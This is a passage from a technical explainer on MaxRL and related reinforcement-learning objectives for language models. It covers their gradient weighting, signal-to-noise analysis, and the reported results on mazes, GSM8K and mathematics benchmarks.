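$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\nabla\,\mathrm{pass@}k .$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$ itself, which keeps only the first term of the gradient. The method, MaxRL, keeps $T$ terms. Since $\nabla\,\mathrm{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, the factors of $k$ cancel and leave a geometric series:

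$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p=\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}\,\nabla p .$$

The fraction is the weight the objective puts on a prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a different weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when groups are large.

| Pass rate | $T=1$ | $T=16$ | $T=128$ | Limit, $1/p$ | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.9 | 72.4 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 10 | 3.3 |
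| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Adding terms matters mainly for hard prompts. Unlike the Jensen bound, the truncated objective approaches $\log p$ from above, because every omitted term is negative. At $p=0.01$, the objective is −0.99 with one term and −3.23 with 16, while $\log p$ is −4.61.

To estimate this gradient, MaxRL samples $G$ outputs and averages $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the correct ones. The estimate is zero if no output is correct, and otherwise has mean $\nabla\log p$. At least one output is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, so the expected gradient is exactly the formula above with $T=G$. Ordinary reinforcement learning divides the same sum by $G$ instead of by the number of correct outputs. Sampling more outputs therefore changes MaxRL's objective as well as reducing the noise, just as raising $K$ does for a variational bound.

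In practice MaxRL also subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over all $G$ outputs, and makes no update when every output is wrong. Skipping the update in that case changes $T$ from $G$ to $G-1$.

### The noise in MaxRL

The policy writes its own traces, so MaxRL is on the $\theta$ side of the theorem. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, gives an exact variance formula from which its SNR follows. Let $C$ be the number of correct outputs and $q=1-(1-p)^G$. Over correct outputs, let $\mu$ be the mean of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ and $v$ its total variance. Without a baseline,

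$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{q^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{q(1-q)\lVert\mu\rVert^2+v\,\mathbb E\big[\tfrac1C;\,C\ge1\big]},$$

where the expectation counts groups with no correct output as zero. For large $G$ the SNR grows as $\sqrt{Gp}$. The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning at $p=0.01$, with $\lVert\mu\rVert^2=v$ and no baseline for either method.

| Outputs per prompt | SNR, ordinary | SNR, MaxRL |
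| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The larger weight on a hard prompt multiplies its signal and noise equally, by about 15 with 16 outputs, so it doesn't lower that prompt's own SNR. But in a batch that also contains easier prompts, the hard ones then contribute much more of the total noise.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* measured the inverse of the squared SNR for whole batches and found that it fell as the number of outputs grew in all three settings: image classification, mazes, and GSM8K problems with a 360-million-parameter language model. GRPO and RLOO showed the same trend. The maze and GSM8K estimates came from repeated draws from a shared pool of outputs, which can understate the noise when the draws are large. The paper doesn't report this measurement for its largest runs, which used Qwen3 models.

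### Results with more outputs per prompt

Image classification allows a direct comparison with exact maximum likelihood, because supervised training maximises $\log p$ exactly. With enough sampled guesses per image, MaxRL closely followed supervised training on ImageNet. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial pass rate, even with many samples.

In the maze experiment, a small transformer was trained for 9,000 steps with 4 to 128 outputs per maze. MaxRL with 4 outputs beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, with a fixed dataset, MaxRL learned more slowly than the other methods at first but overtook them after about 30 epochs.

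All the Qwen3 runs used 16 outputs per prompt, so they do not test the effect of a larger group. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

These experiments show that training with the MaxRL objective can work better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate the benefit of keeping more terms. In the maze runs, a larger group raised $T$ and reduced noise at the same time. Holding $T$ fixed while sampling more outputs would separate the two effects.

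The closest approximation to $\log p$ may not be the best objective for a short training run. Zheng studies a family of objectives with weights close to $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ is ordinary reinforcement learning and $\gamma=1$ is MaxRL. The unbiased estimator for each objective multiplies the average over correct outputs by a factor that depends on $C$. When one of 16 outputs is correct, the factor is 1/16 at $\gamma=0$, 1 at $\gamma=1$ and 8.5 at $\gamma=2$.

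Raising $\gamma$ thus makes training depend more on groups with very few correct outputs, where the noise is greatest. Zheng proposes choosing $\gamma$ to maximise the expected gain in the evaluation metric for a step of fixed length, minus a penalty for noise. The best value can be below 1. The argument is theoretical and includes no training runs to show how much the choice matters.

### Optimising the best of several outputs

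Other methods optimise pass@$k$ for a single $k$, which can flatten the objective on prompts that the policy already solves fairly often. At $k=16$, the weight on $\nabla p$ is about 13.8 for a pass rate of 0.01 but only 0.0005 for a pass rate of 0.5. MaxRL's weight never falls below 1, because its objective includes the pass@1 term.

This may help explain why MaxRL beat PKPO, an earlier pass@$k$ method, even on the metric that PKPO optimised. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports pass@16 scores on mazes of 92.2% for MaxRL and 76.7% for PKPO, and pass@1 scores of 84.4% and 74.5%. On GSM8K, the pass@16 scores were 60.3% for MaxRL and 53.6% for PKPO, and the pass@1 scores were 33.2% and 30.7%.

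Max@$k$, the expected highest reward among $k$ outputs, generalises pass@$k$ to continuous rewards. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) show in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that several existing estimators differ mainly in their baselines. PKPO credits each output with the average amount by which it beats the best of $k-1$ others. This credit is never negative, so PKPO never directly lowers an output's probability.

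An ordinary leave-one-out baseline would bias the gradient, because every other output's credit also depends on the reward of the output being evaluated. Takashiro and colleagues also leave that output out when calculating the other outputs' credits for the baseline. An output's credit is then the average best reward in groups of $k$ that contain it, minus the average in groups that exclude it. If one of four outputs is correct and $k=2$, PKPO's credits are 1, 0, 0 and 0, while theirs are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

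Both estimators have the same expected gradient for a given policy, so any reduction in variance raises the SNR. When Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with $k=2$, gradient variance at the end of training was 77.4% lower with their method than with PKPO. They estimated the variance from Adam's running averages, and the two policies had diverged by then, so the change in SNR can't be calculated directly from this figure. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the new baseline improved average pass@256 by 2.4% for this model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
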